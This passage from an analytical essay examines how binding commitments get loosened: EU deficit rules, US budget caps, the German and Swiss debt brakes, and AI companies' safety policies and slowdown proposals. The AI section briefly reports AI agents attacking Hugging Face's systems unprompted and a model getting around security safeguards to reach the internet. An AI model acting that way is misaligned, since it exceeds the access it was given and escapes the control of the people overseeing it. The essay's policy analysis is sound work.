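Records of what companies spent in those months would help to separate the explanations. If companies slowed down well before November 2025 because the standards were missing, that would support the Commission's explanation. If they slowed down when the proposal appeared, that would suggest the prospect of relief caused some of the damage.

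The months before December 2027 should be more informative, because the standards may be ready and the authorities working by then. If companies are still unprepared and ask for more time, the missing standards will no longer explain why.

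## Budget rules relaxed by the governments they bind

The EU's legislators were at least a separate body from the carmakers whose targets they relaxed. But when a government limits its own borrowing, the politicians who would have to enforce the limit are the ones who want to spend, and many of the taxpayers who will repay the debt are too young to vote. Knowing this, governments have tried to protect their budget rules with courts, painful penalties, two-thirds majorities and referendums.

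### Finance ministers judging each other

EU governments agreed in the 1990s to keep their annual deficits below 3% of GDP and their debts below 60%. The Stability and Growth Pact of 1997 added deadlines and a sequence of steps against a country that borrowed too much. The Commission recommends each step, and the national finance ministers, meeting as the Council, vote on it. A country that ignores the ministers' recommendations gets a formal notice. If it ignores that too, they can demand an interest-free deposit or impose a fine.

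In autumn 2003 the Commission asked the ministers to give notice to both France and Germany, on softened terms that gave the two countries until 2005 to get their deficits under control. The European Central Bank said in its *Statement of the Governing Council on the ECOFIN Council conclusions* that even this stretched the rules to the limit. On 25 November the recommendations failed to get the required majority of the ministers' votes. The ministers instead welcomed promises from the two governments to bring their deficits below 3% of GDP by 2005, and put both procedures on hold.

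The voting rules made this easy. A notice needed two-thirds of the weighted votes of the euro countries, and only the accused country could not vote, so France and Germany voted on each other's cases. In the French case, the other euro countries had 60 votes, so 21 were enough to block a notice, and Germany alone had 10. The remaining ministers could expect to face the same procedure one day. Three weeks earlier, only the Netherlands, Austria and Finland had opposed postponing the French decision, according to Agence Europe's *Postponement until 25 November of decision on French excessive deficit* (2003). The expectation of future dealings, which can help two traders keep each other honest, can also let ministers exchange leniency.

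#### What the court could and could not do

The Commission sued, and the European Court of Justice divided the case into two parts in *Commission v Council* (2004), case C-27/04. It annulled the Council's decision to put the procedures on hold, because the Pact's regulation listed the only situations in which the Council could do that, and a promise by the country concerned was not one of them. The Council also could not change its earlier recommendations unless the Commission proposed it.

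The court would not review the failed votes. The judges reasoned that when a recommendation falls short of the required majority, the Council has taken no decision, so there is nothing to annul. They accepted that a procedure could stall in practice because the ministers kept voting down the next step. They noted that the Commission could bring a case for failure to act instead, but left open whether such a case could force the ministers to give notice.

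The ministers therefore could not replace the rules with softer ones, but they could still choose not to act. The Commission put off any further recommendations until the autumn, and King (2004) reported in *Commission go-slow over budget deficits* that the ruling seemed to leave the Council free to ignore them. Daniel Gros, who ran a Brussels think tank, told VOA that the Council still made the final decision on fines.

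In 2005 the governments changed the regulation itself. Countries got six months to respond to a recommendation instead of four, and the Council could extend a deadline after an unexpected downturn. The changes allowed much the same leniency as in 2003, but the Commission had proposed them and the governments had followed the proper procedure, so the court had no grounds to object. The judges had protected the procedure for changing the commitment, much as the UK Supreme Court did when it held MWB and Rock to their clause requiring changes in writing.

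### Cuts designed to hurt both parties

The US Budget Control Act of 2011, passed as part of a deal to raise the federal debt limit, relied on a penalty that neither party wanted. From 2012 to 2021 it capped discretionary spending, the roughly 30% of the federal budget that Congress sets every year. It also created a bipartisan committee to find further savings. If Congress did not enact at least $1.2 trillion of them, automatic cuts would follow. These would take about $55 billion a year from defence, which Republicans were keenest to protect, and as much from other programmes, which mattered more to Democrats.

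The cuts were a threat that lawmakers hoped never to carry out. In *The Budget Control Act* (2019), the Congressional Research Service quotes an author of the 1985 law that first used such cuts, who said the aim had always been to force a compromise.

Suppose each party counts a dollar cut from the programmes it favours as a loss of 1, and a dollar cut from the other side's as a gain of 0.5. If each side's programmes are cut by 55, each party has a net loss of 27.5. If the committee's compromise would give each party a loss of only 10, both prefer it to the cuts. But they can agree to cancel the cuts, which leaves neither with a loss. Parties that foresee this have little reason to accept the compromise, just as the firm had little reason to buy the filter.

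A one-sided penalty would have been more credible. If all 110 in cuts came from domestic programmes, Republicans would gain 55 and refuse to cancel the cuts, but they would also have no reason to help the committee succeed. Lawmakers needed a penalty that hurt both parties so that both would negotiate, but because it hurt both, neither would defend it afterwards.

The committee failed. This fits the theory, though the parties disagreed so much about taxes and benefits that it might have failed anyway. The cuts did take effect in March 2013, after Congress had delayed them by two months and reduced them by $24 billion. Congress then raised the caps four times. The table's figures for the last law come from the Congressional Research Service. The rest come from *Discretionary Appropriations Under the Budget Control Act* (Gullo 2019), which Gullo presented to the Senate on behalf of the Congressional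 Budget Office (CBO).

| Law | Years covered | Automatic cuts to the caps ($ billion) | Raise in the caps ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bipartisan Budget Act of 2013 | 2014–15 | 182 | 63 |
| Bipartisan Budget Act of 2015 | 2016–17 | 181 | 80 |
| Bipartisan Budget Act of 2018 | 2018–19 | 182 | 296 |
| Bipartisan Budget Act of 2019 | 2020–21 | 179 | 321 |

Neither party could easily restore only the spending it favoured, because a bill normally needs 60 of the 100 votes in the Senate. Each of these laws raised the caps for both defence and domestic programmes, and some members insisted on equal increases.

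At first, the parties offset the spending they restored with savings elsewhere. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Increasing the BCA Spending Limits*, the Congressional Budget Office estimated that the law that raised the Budget Control Act's limits in 2013 would add $62 billion in spending through the higher limits and save $85 billion through its other provisions. In 2015 the figures were $79 billion and $80 billion, but in 2018 they were $290 billion and $38 billion.

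Some of the savings came from prolonging automatic cuts to benefit programmes, such as a 2% cut in certain Medicare payments. These cuts were due to end in 2021, but by 2019 Congress had extended them to 2029. They probably lasted because they helped both parties pay for higher spending caps.

#### What restraint remained

The four laws added $760 billion to the caps, slightly more than the $724 billion that the automatic cuts had removed. Over the ten years the caps totaled about $11.29 trillion, compared with $11.26 trillion in the original law. They were a total of about $230 billion below the original plan up to 2017 and about $260 billion above it afterwards.

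The CBO had expected the original caps to save $935 billion over the decade, but Congress and the president could exempt any amount by labelling it as war or emergency spending. By 2019 exempt spending had reached $984 billion, of which $723 billion carried the war label. Much of this paid for actual wars, but the CBO estimates that about $50 billion a year went to routine defence activities that belonged in the ordinary budget. At that rate, the total over ten years would be about $500 billion, which suggests that a little under half of the expected saving survived. This rough estimate assumes that spending would otherwise have kept pace with inflation and that lawmakers would not have used the label without the caps.

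Nearly all the restraint came in the early years. According to figures in the Congressional Research Service's *Discretionary Spending Levels Under the Bipartisan Budget Act of 2018*, the 2018 caps, after the raise, were $44 billion below the 2011 level adjusted for inflation. Routine spending labeled as war funding was enough to fill that gap. Discretionary spending fell 17% in real terms between 2011 and 2018, but Gullo attributes much of the fall to the withdrawal from Iraq and the end of the stimulus that followed the 2008 crisis.

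### A two-thirds majority in Berlin

Germany's constitution has limited the federal government's borrowing since the "debt brake" of 2009, which capped the structural deficit, meaning the deficit adjusted for the state of the economy, at 0.35% of GDP. Changing the limit takes two-thirds of the members of the Bundestag, the lower house, and two-thirds of the votes in the Bundesrat, which represents the states. Until lawmakers changed it, judges could enforce it, and in November 2023 the Constitutional Court stopped the government from moving €60 billion of unused borrowing authority approved for the pandemic into a climate fund.

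The conservative CDU/CSU promised to keep Germany's debt brake in its programme for the February 2025 election. Two days after the party won, its leader Friedrich Merz ruled out a reform in the near future, as the critical commentary *Merz und die Schuldenbremse* recounts. On 18 March, the Bundestag passed an amendment with 513 votes, 24 more than necessary, according to Euronews (2025). The Bundesrat approved it on 21 March by 53 votes of 69, with 46 needed. Defence and security spending above 1% of GDP no longer counts towards the limit, nor does a new fund of up to €500 billion for infrastructure and climate projects.

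The outgoing Bundestag passed the amendment. In its successor, due to meet on 25 March, the far-right AfD and the Left Party could together block any constitutional change, according to Clean Energy Wire's *German parliament adopts reform to allow €500 bln new debt for infrastructure*. The three parties behind the amendment would have been seven seats short of the required two-thirds majority, so it would have failed a week later. Oppenhoff's *Bundestag adopts historic fiscal package* (2025) reports that several opposition parties asked the Constitutional Court to stop the special session, but it went ahead.

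Merz's party and the Social Democrats also needed the Greens, who at first refused. Rahn's *Germany* (2025) reports that the Greens got €100 billion of the new fund for climate investment. Noerr's *Bundestag approves exemption from the debt brake for defence spending* (2025) adds that the negotiations also widened the exemption. The other two parties gave up little because the money was borrowed, whereas the neighbours of the filter plant would have demanded compensation from the firm itself, which made a waiver too expensive to be worth seeking. A two-thirds rule brings more parties into the negotiation, but it protects a limit only if enough of them want to keep it, or at least can't agree on how to spend the money.

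That seems to be the case now. A commission on further reform of the debt brake could not agree and was expected to give the government three rival proposals, according to n-tv's *Kommission zur Reform der Schuldenbremse kann sich offenbar nicht einigen* (2026). The Stuttgarter Zeitung's *Schwarz-Rot* (2026) reports that the governing parties disagree as well.

### A popular vote in Switzerland

Switzerland also has a constitutional debt brake, in force since 2003, but changing it takes a referendum with majorities of both voters and cantons, the Swiss states. The brake limits federal spending to revenue, adjusted for the state of the economy. Parliament can exceed this limit in exceptional circumstances by a qualified majority, but must make up the excess in later years, as *The Swiss Debt Brake* (2013) explains.

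Swiss voters approved the debt brake in 2001 with 84.7% in favour. According to the Federal Finance Administration's *Debt brake*, federal debt fell by about 27 billion francs between 2003 and 2019. Avenir Suisse (2024), a think tank, estimates that without the brake the federal government would pay over 4 billion francs more in interest every year. But spending per person has risen by about 20% in real terms since 2003, because tax revenue grew faster than the economy. Swiss politicians could spend more every year without breaking the rule, so they have had less reason than German politicians to abandon it.

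According to a Swiss government brochure, the federal government spent 30 billion francs under the exception during the pandemic, and Parliament then gave itself until 2035 to make up the money. The usual six-year period would have meant making up 5 billion a year. Parliament could extend the deadline with an ordinary law because the constitutional rule that voters approved requires repayment but doesn't set a deadline.

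A referendum requirement binds a government more tightly than a two-thirds majority requirement. Merz's coalition went from ruling out a reform to amending the German constitution in under a month, and it used the outgoing parliament after voters had already elected a new one. A Swiss government would have to campaign in public for months and could not choose which electorate to ask. It also could not settle the matter privately with one reluctant group, as Merz did with the Greens. But voters enjoy public spending too, and a majority of them could approve more debt. The 84.7% vote for the Swiss rule suggests that it has lasted partly because voters, who hold the veto, like it.

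Judges are less tempted than legislators or voters to relax budget rules, because they have no budget to spend. But they can enforce a rule only as written, and only when someone brings a case. Governments that lost in the European Court of Justice or Germany's Constitutional Court could still change the rule.

### Whether the rules deserved to be loosened

The governments that relaxed these rules had reasons beyond wanting to spend more. In 2003 the ministers argued that France and Germany could no longer meet their deadlines because the economy had grown more slowly than forecast. The Commission did not dispute the economic case but objected that the Council had acted without its proposal. The ministers replied that the Commission had refused to make one.

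Merz's case for more defence spending is stronger. Russia was at war in Ukraine, and a public clash between Donald Trump and Ukraine's president on 28 February 2025 made American protection look doubtful. Nobody drafting the brake in 2009 could have planned for this. The leaders of the European Commission and Denmark, who would benefit from a stronger German army, welcomed the change (DW, 2025). Researchers who compared Switzerland with a statistical model of the country without its brake found no overall loss of public investment, but lower military spending. A strict limit may therefore do the most harm to defence, where Germany wanted an exception.

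The argument applies less well to the €500 billion fund. Germany's bridges had been decaying for years, and only the approaching change of parliament made the fund urgent. *Merz und die Schuldenbremse* cites a study of the first half of 2026 by the ifo Institute, an economic research centre. The study found that more than half of what the government borrowed for the fund produced no matching increase in federal investment, mainly because the government invested less from its ordinary budget than before. If the purpose was to repair a neglected network, total investment should have risen by about as much as the borrowing.

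Rules can also provide for such needs in advance. The EU has an escape clause that lets governments spend up to 1.5% of GDP extra on defence for four years without facing a deficit procedure. Eighteen countries besides Italy use it, according to cash.ch's *Wegen Energiekrise*. The Commission has since proposed extending the clause to energy investment, within the same 1.5% limit. Governments may keep finding new uses for such an exception, but a fixed ceiling still limits the cost.

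It is hard to tell how much budget rules restrain borrowing, because countries that adopt strict ones would often have borrowed less anyway. German public debt fell from roughly 80% of GDP in 2010 to 62.8% in 2025. The debt brake probably helped, but so did economic growth and very low interest rates. cash.ch's *Expertengremium rechnet mit stark steigender Verschuldung in Deutschland* reports that Germany's Stability Council, which monitors public finances, expects debt to reach 78.25% in 2030. On that forecast, five years of looser rules would reverse almost all of the fall since 2010. The finance minister, Lars Klingbeil, replies that putting off repairs would cost far more in the long run.

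Germany's council of economic experts wants the constitution to require the government to pay for a growing share of defence from ordinary revenue, starting in 2031, according to taz's *Wirtschaftsexperten zu Haushalt für 2027*. The burden would fall on later governments. Passing it would take a two-thirds majority, so the minority that met a week too late to block the loosening of the budget rules could block the amendment.

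## AI companies: safety policies and a joint slowdown

Changing the debt brake in Germany or Switzerland takes a vote that a government might lose, but an AI company can change its safety policy as soon as its managers agree. Since 2023 the companies that build the most capable AI systems have published policies describing the safeguards a model needs before they train or release it. In 2026 some of their leaders called on the industry to slow down, partly because AI systems had begun to do much of the work of building their successors.

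A company can rewrite its own safety policy or postpone its own project without anyone else's consent, so doing either is a change of mind rather than a renegotiation. Rivals can release each other from a slowdown only if they have agreed on one. Their separate policies are still relevant, because some of them let a company relax its rules when a rival does.

### A pledge its maker could withdraw

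Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. Version 2.2 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) describes it as a public commitment not to train or deploy models that could cause a catastrophe unless safeguards keep the risk acceptable. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company had committed to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability.

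Version 3.0 dropped that pledge on 24 February 2026. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) instead provides for risk reports and a roadmap of safety plans, with rules for external review. Semafor reported at the time that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

Anthropic's main reason was a collective action problem. A company that stops alone falls behind while less careful rivals carry on. A country that cuts its emissions alone has the same problem. But this was already true in 2023, when Anthropic made the pledge. By 2026 the pledge had probably become harder to keep, because the models were closer to the levels at which the company might have had to stop.

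People disagree about whether this was a broken promise. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, which an Anthropic employee wrote in a personal capacity, points out that the company could always revise the policy and had always warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not adhere to similar ones. It concedes that readers could easily have thought that Anthropic had irrevocably bound itself. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, by the blogger thezvi, says that many outsiders who follow the company closely concluded that it had broken its commitments.

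Both accounts can be true, because the text allowed the change and people relied on the pledge anyway. Nobody outside the company could enforce the pledge or had to agree to its withdrawal. Anthropic (2026) called the policy a voluntary framework when it announced the new version. Going by the dates that Anthropic lists and those on the policies, the company has published at least nine versions since 2023, five of them between February and July 2026. Frequent revision does not always loosen a policy, and GovAI notes that the first version committed the company to regular updates.

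Reputation can still deter a company from revising its policy, possibly through recruiting. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), writes that he asks new recruits who joined because of some responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down, and that those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. In a reply to the essay, thezvi suspects that some candidates praise whatever they think Anthropic wants to hear. Even if the effect is as strong as Amodei believes, it depends on recruits having a more careful company to join, and they have none if every company relaxes the rule they care about.

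### Clauses that one rival can set off

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* has an appendix called "Commitments Related to Competitors", and version 3.4 (2026), which took effect in July, keeps it. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 has a similar clause, which lets the company adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment, and check that it did not meaningfully add to the overall danger.

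Suppose five companies each test every new model for three months before release, and one of them stops. If the other four have policies that let them stop once any rival has, all four may now stop, and testing could end with every company having kept to the letter of its policy. If their policies require two rivals to have stopped, the four must go on testing.

The result is much the same as joint release, though the companies never have to meet or agree. Conditions like OpenAI's slow the process, but OpenAI itself decides whether they are satisfied.

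One argument for such clauses is that the threat is credible. A company that threatens to match a careless rival would gain by doing so, unlike the regulator that threatened to close the factory. But the threat deters only a rival that would rather see everyone careful than everyone careless, and that expects the others to catch up with it. A developer that never cared about the tests has no reason to fear that its rivals will drop them too. If they do, the public loses the protection of all five.

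### The calls to slow down

In July 2026, 1,224 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter about automated AI research, and OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter (thezvi, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*). The signers wanted tools that would help the world "pace" development, and they warned of AI systems that design their successors faster than anyone can understand or control. Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, told Fortune (2026) that the signers he had spoken to did not want a pause. He said the companies wanted to be able to slow down at some point, with a third party's support.

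An option to slow down is nearly the opposite of a commitment to do so. Schelling's house buyer gained by giving up an option, whereas a company that keeps this one can still decide to carry on when the time comes.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, went further on 12 September and gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI builds better AI. He thought this had sped up sharply since the summer. The second was that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the computer systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without anyone asking them to. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet.

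Amodei proposed three steps. Companies would admit *embedded evaluators*, outside experts with access like an employee's. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed only to the first step. Amodei conceded that some of the coordination in the second step would be "legally challenging" and need government support.

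Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, replied the same day that he agreed and would also admit evaluators, according to Financial Express' *‘We must slow the pace’* (2026). Elon Musk, who runs the rival company xAI, wrote that Amodei was right. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither man endorsed the whole plan. Days later, according to Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*, Altman said the companies need not wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption, and that by pacing he did not mean stopping.

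OpenAI did pause some work on its own that month. It delayed training its most powerful systems after one of its models got around security safeguards to reach the internet, according to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*. On 29 September Donald Trump and six technology companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which is voluntary and which no court can enforce. The Associated Press described it as an agreement under which the companies police themselves through internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee.

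The companies kept releasing more capable models through the autumn, according to a Washington Post report that The Tribune repeated in *Human control must set limits on superintelligence, says OpenAIs Sam Altman*. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, examined Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff. It estimated that the company was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*.

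#### Two essays on one day

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model from November to January. Pretraining is the first and most expensive stage of building a model. He said no incident had prompted the delay, and that he would extend it if he was not satisfied with progress on safety. After training any model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using it in research on making future models more capable.

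Amodei called the six weeks substantial, since American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that smaller-scale research continues and will make up for part of the delay. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that he described these measures as experiments, not permanent commitments. WPXI adds that Anthropic's shares, which had begun trading on 19 November, rose 15.9% that day. Investors don't seem to have thought the delay would be ruinous, though one day's trading is weak evidence.

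Hours later Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published an essay of their own. They proposed shared limits on how far AI may surpass people, and said the limits could rise as safety techniques improve. A company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each threshold. According to Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* (2026), they wrote that OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control, and that every leading developer should be willing to make the same commitment. UA.News noted on 3 December that Altman and Brockman assign no role to government and do not say what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

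None of these steps is a binding joint pause. Anthropic's delay binds only Anthropic, which can end it, and OpenAI's essay is an invitation. Any prediction of how a joint slowdown would hold up therefore has to rely on the theory and on agreements in other fields.

### Who could end a joint pause

*Coordinated Pausing*, a proposal also published by GovAI, describes four versions of a scheme in which developers test their models, stop if they find dangerous capabilities, and resume only after meeting safety thresholds. The last column of the table is inferred from the theory, not taken from the proposal.

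| Version | What makes developers pause | Who could end the pause early |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary | Public pressure | Each developer alone |
| Collective agreement | Their promises to each other | All the developers together |
| Single auditor | One auditor tests several developers' models, and all pause if any model fails | The developers, if together they can replace or instruct the auditor |
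| Legal duty | The law | The legislature, or an agency with discretion over the rule |

In the collective agreement, one developer could also simply cheat. This is a separate danger, and evaluators and punishments can do more about it.

#### A cheat that would have to fall behind

Suppose two companies agree to pause, but one secretly trains for six weeks and the other has an even chance of discovering it. If each week of lead is worth the same to whichever company holds it, cheating is worthwhile on average unless the cheater expects to end up at least six weeks behind if caught. Since it would be six weeks ahead when caught, it would have to stop for at least twelve weeks while its rival trained.

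Embedded evaluators would make this much easier. If they raised the chance of discovery to nine in ten, falling about five days behind would be enough to deter cheating, and the cheat would have to stop for less than seven weeks. The shorter penalty is also safer for everyone else, because under the twelve-week penalty the rival would end up twice as far beyond the agreed limit as the cheat had gone.

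The rival would gladly impose this penalty, just as the cheated trader welcomed the month of amends. But the cheat has to accept it, and it still has the better model while it waits. It will accept only if it prefers being behind within the pact to being ahead in an open race. When a better model also speeds up research on the next one, the lead may grow in the meantime, and a penalty of fixed length won't deter a company that expects to keep its lead permanently.

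The cheat could also offer its rival the new model, or the research behind it, perhaps with some money, in exchange for dropping the penalty. The rival would catch up at once instead of spending months and billions of dollars doing so. Both companies might prefer this deal to the penalty, in which case the pause would end and neither company would complain. Barrett raised the same objection to treaties with few punishers, but here the offer might include the dangerous technology itself.

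#### When both companies want to resume

Now suppose neither company cheats. Pausing costs each company 5 a month in lost business. Going ahead would give each company an expected loss of 8 from accidents and scandal, and would give everyone else an expected loss of 30. Both companies prefer to pause.

Then a third developer, which never joined the pause, starts to catch up. The pause can now prevent only part of the danger, worth 3 to each company and 12 to everyone else. It is still worth keeping, because the companies give up 10 in total and it prevents losses of 18. But each company gives up 5 to avoid a loss of 3, so both want to resume, and they can quickly agree to do so. Like the factory's neighbours, the public would bear most of the loss but have no part in the agreement.

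The companies have described something like the third developer in this invented example. Amodei says that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, and he gives the danger of authoritarian states developing powerful AI first as a reason not to stop. So if a joint pause leaves out some capable developers, its members have a reason to end it from the start. His third step, coordination with China, would address this, though a larger pact is harder to agree on.

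Companies could loosen the limits in OpenAI's proposal without formally changing it. If limits rise as confidence in safety grows, somebody has to judge that confidence. OpenAI concedes, in a passage quoted in Mint's *‘People must remain in control of future’*, that interpreting such standards will always involve some judgment. It wants to set thresholds by *perplexity*, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that laboratories calculate this differently, as UA.News reports. Companies that all wanted to proceed could agree on a more lenient calculation, much as IndyMac and its regulator found a way to count capital that had not yet arrived.

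### What competition law does to a pact

American antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors that limit what they produce, and a private pact between AI companies to hold back better products may well be such an agreement. If it is, a company that sued a rival for breaking the pact would probably lose, because courts generally refuse to enforce illegal contracts. The lawsuit might also provide evidence for an antitrust case against the company that brought it.

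This is why some in the industry want an exemption. It would let rivals discuss a slowdown without legal risk, and might let a court enforce what they agreed. But it would help only if a company broke the agreement. Companies that may lawfully agree to slow down may presumably also agree to stop, and they would have a legal forum in which to do it. Without an exemption, the companies' reluctance to be seen negotiating might even help a pause last, much as a law against talking might help a cartel last.

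*How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request for an exemption a ruse. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*, which opposes pacing altogether, argues that heavy regulation would strangle new companies and mostly benefit incumbents like Anthropic. In October 2025, David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, similarly accused an Anthropic co-founder of regulatory capture, in which companies shape the rules that govern them. Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, thought the company's worries were sincere. The economist Alex Tabarrok, cited by UA.News, replies that real capture happens slowly and mostly in private, whereas this debate is public and the public is wary of the industry.

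Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, opposes an unregulated race but notes that Amodei wants to slow a race his own company is winning. If a pause kept the companies in their current order, the leader would have a selfish reason to maintain the pause. The companies could not jointly end it without the leader's consent, and the leader would refuse.

So the leader's gain from a pause, which makes critics suspicious, could make the pause last longer. Similarly, the climate punishment works because the punishers profit from it. But the leader would defend only the parts of the pause that protected its position, which may not be the parts that make AI safer. For instance, it would have no reason to defend an expensive safety test that every company had to pass. Companies trailing the leader would also have more reason to cheat.

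### Evaluators who can report but not refuse

In Amodei's September essay, embedded evaluators verify that a company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess whether its models and training methods behave as intended. Their role does not include refusing permission. He compares them to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks, but those supervisors work for an authority that can close the bank.

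An evaluator who only reports can expose a breach, which is important because a pact can't work if nobody can tell who has stopped. A report does less when all the companies agree to release each other from the pact, since they will probably announce that they are resuming. It would still matter if it reached someone with the power and the wish to stop them.

The evaluators' access is also limited. Six METR researchers have worked at Anthropic with employee-like access since mid-October, according to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge* (2026). But thezvi writes that companies are withholding some of what they promised evaluators in order to protect their intellectual property. Diario TI reports that, for commercial reasons, Anthropic withheld much of the evidence behind METR's estimate of its speed.

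Evaluators' financial ties are another difficulty. The American Conservative reports that Anthropic has also hired the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator, for $1 billion over five years. It adds that METR, which says it takes no money from AI companies, gets some of its funding from a foundation whose co-founder now works at Anthropic. The report comes from an opponent of the whole plan, and neither tie shows that an evaluator has been lenient.

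Dewatripont and Maskin's outsider had a reason to be stubborn, because a reputation for refusing brought him business. An AI company that wants its safety claims believed might also pay for a stubborn evaluator. But if the company mainly wants a good report, an evaluator worried about losing a fee of $200 million a year has a reason to provide one, because the company can end the fee. If a public body appointed and paid the evaluator, the evaluator would not face that pressure, though the public body would still have to resist the companies.

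### Putting the lock in a statute

Amodei agrees that voluntary measures are not enough. In June he called for binding rules like those for aircraft. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* describes a framework from Anthropic under which a government agency could block or withdraw dangerous models. His November essay proposes five elements for a law covering only the leading developers.

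Companies would assess risks whenever they started to train a leading model or use one internally. Agencies or licensed testers would examine models, and regulators could block their release, training or internal use. All leading developers would accept embedded evaluators. For the first 60 to 90 days, developers could not use a much more capable model to help build its successors, except in safety work. Regulators would also stop developers from training or deploying models beyond certain capability thresholds unless safety had improved to match.

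A law would bind companies that never agreed to slow down, and companies that did agree could no longer decide for themselves to resume. Much depends on which parts of the law an agency could relax without going back to Congress. According to Diario TI and UA.News, the agency could lengthen the 60 to 90 days, and only narrow exceptions would allow earlier use. That is close to the filter rule without a waiver. But Amodei leaves the values of the capability thresholds to the agency, which could raise a threshold that became awkward for every company.

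The timing of the check also matters. A regulator deciding whether to block a finished model faces much the same choice as the filter regulator did after the deadline, because the company has already spent billions of dollars and customers are waiting. If the company has to ask before it starts training, the regulator has far less to lose by refusing, so it is more likely to refuse. The rule that makes companies assess risks before training could be more effective than the power to block a release, if the agency has the power to refuse at that stage and can judge a model that does not exist yet.

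#### Lobbying by all the companies at once

When one company wants a rule relaxed, its rivals may object, particularly if they have already paid to comply. When all of them want it relaxed, legislators hear the same argument from everyone who knows the technology. The EU postponed its AI Act under broad pressure from industry, though the standards were also late, which was a better reason for the delay.

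Something similar may have happened in the US before there was any rule to relax. In October 2026 a draft bill that Anthropic had promoted in Congress leaked. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, says it is the only federal bill the company's lobbyists have promoted. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that he called it an industry draft that would override certain state laws and let the government block models only when catastrophe is imminent. One of Anthropic's lobbyists then promised to revise it, according to UA.News. Amodei now writes that he will make passing his five elements a top priority, but Bullock predicts that the company will keep opposing strong laws. The company's support for a specific bill would be better evidence of its position than another essay.

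Amodei's essay and the draft also differ over state laws. Amodei wants federal law to set a minimum and leave states mostly free to go further. Companies that wanted relief would then have to persuade Congress and every state with a stricter rule. But Congress could later override all the states in a single vote, so state laws make the commitment harder to abandon only as long as Congress lets them stand.

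#### Those who want a ban

Other critics think the proposal is far too weak. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have introduced a bill that would permanently ban any AI that surpasses human intellectual abilities and pause advanced development until Congress passes comprehensive rules. Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI says Amodei's waiting periods are too short and nothing in the proposal would stop progress from speeding up dramatically.

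Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project object to judging models one at a time. They argue that nobody can reliably tell how dangerous a future model will be, so companies might carry on as before with official approval. This matters for renegotiation because, if the evidence about a model is unclear and every company wants to proceed, an agency can approve it without appearing to waive anything.

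A ban would leave less room for that, because it would apply whether or not a particular model was safe. People could still argue about whether a system had surpassed human abilities. A ban would also block systems that turned out to be safe and useful, just as a rigid rule closes the factory whose filter costs 60. Amodei calls a pause "infeasible and undesirable", though he promises to stop if he comes to believe that nobody can build AI safely. thezvi asks why anyone should expect Anthropic to notice if that were the case, and whether Amodei would support a pause that included every relevant developer.

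Unlike the permanent part of the bill, the temporary part ends when Congress passes comprehensive rules. This is a weakness because the companies would have a strong incentive to help write lenient rules quickly.

Whichever law passed, the companies could not easily get it repealed. The midterm elections gave Democrats a majority in Congress, Punto Informatico reports, but Trump can veto what they pass, and anyone later trying to repeal a law would face the same obstacles. Leaving a law unenforced is much easier. An agency that answers to a president who dislikes the law can decline to block anything, as the EU's finance ministers declined to vote for the next step against France and Germany, and a court may then have no decision to annul.
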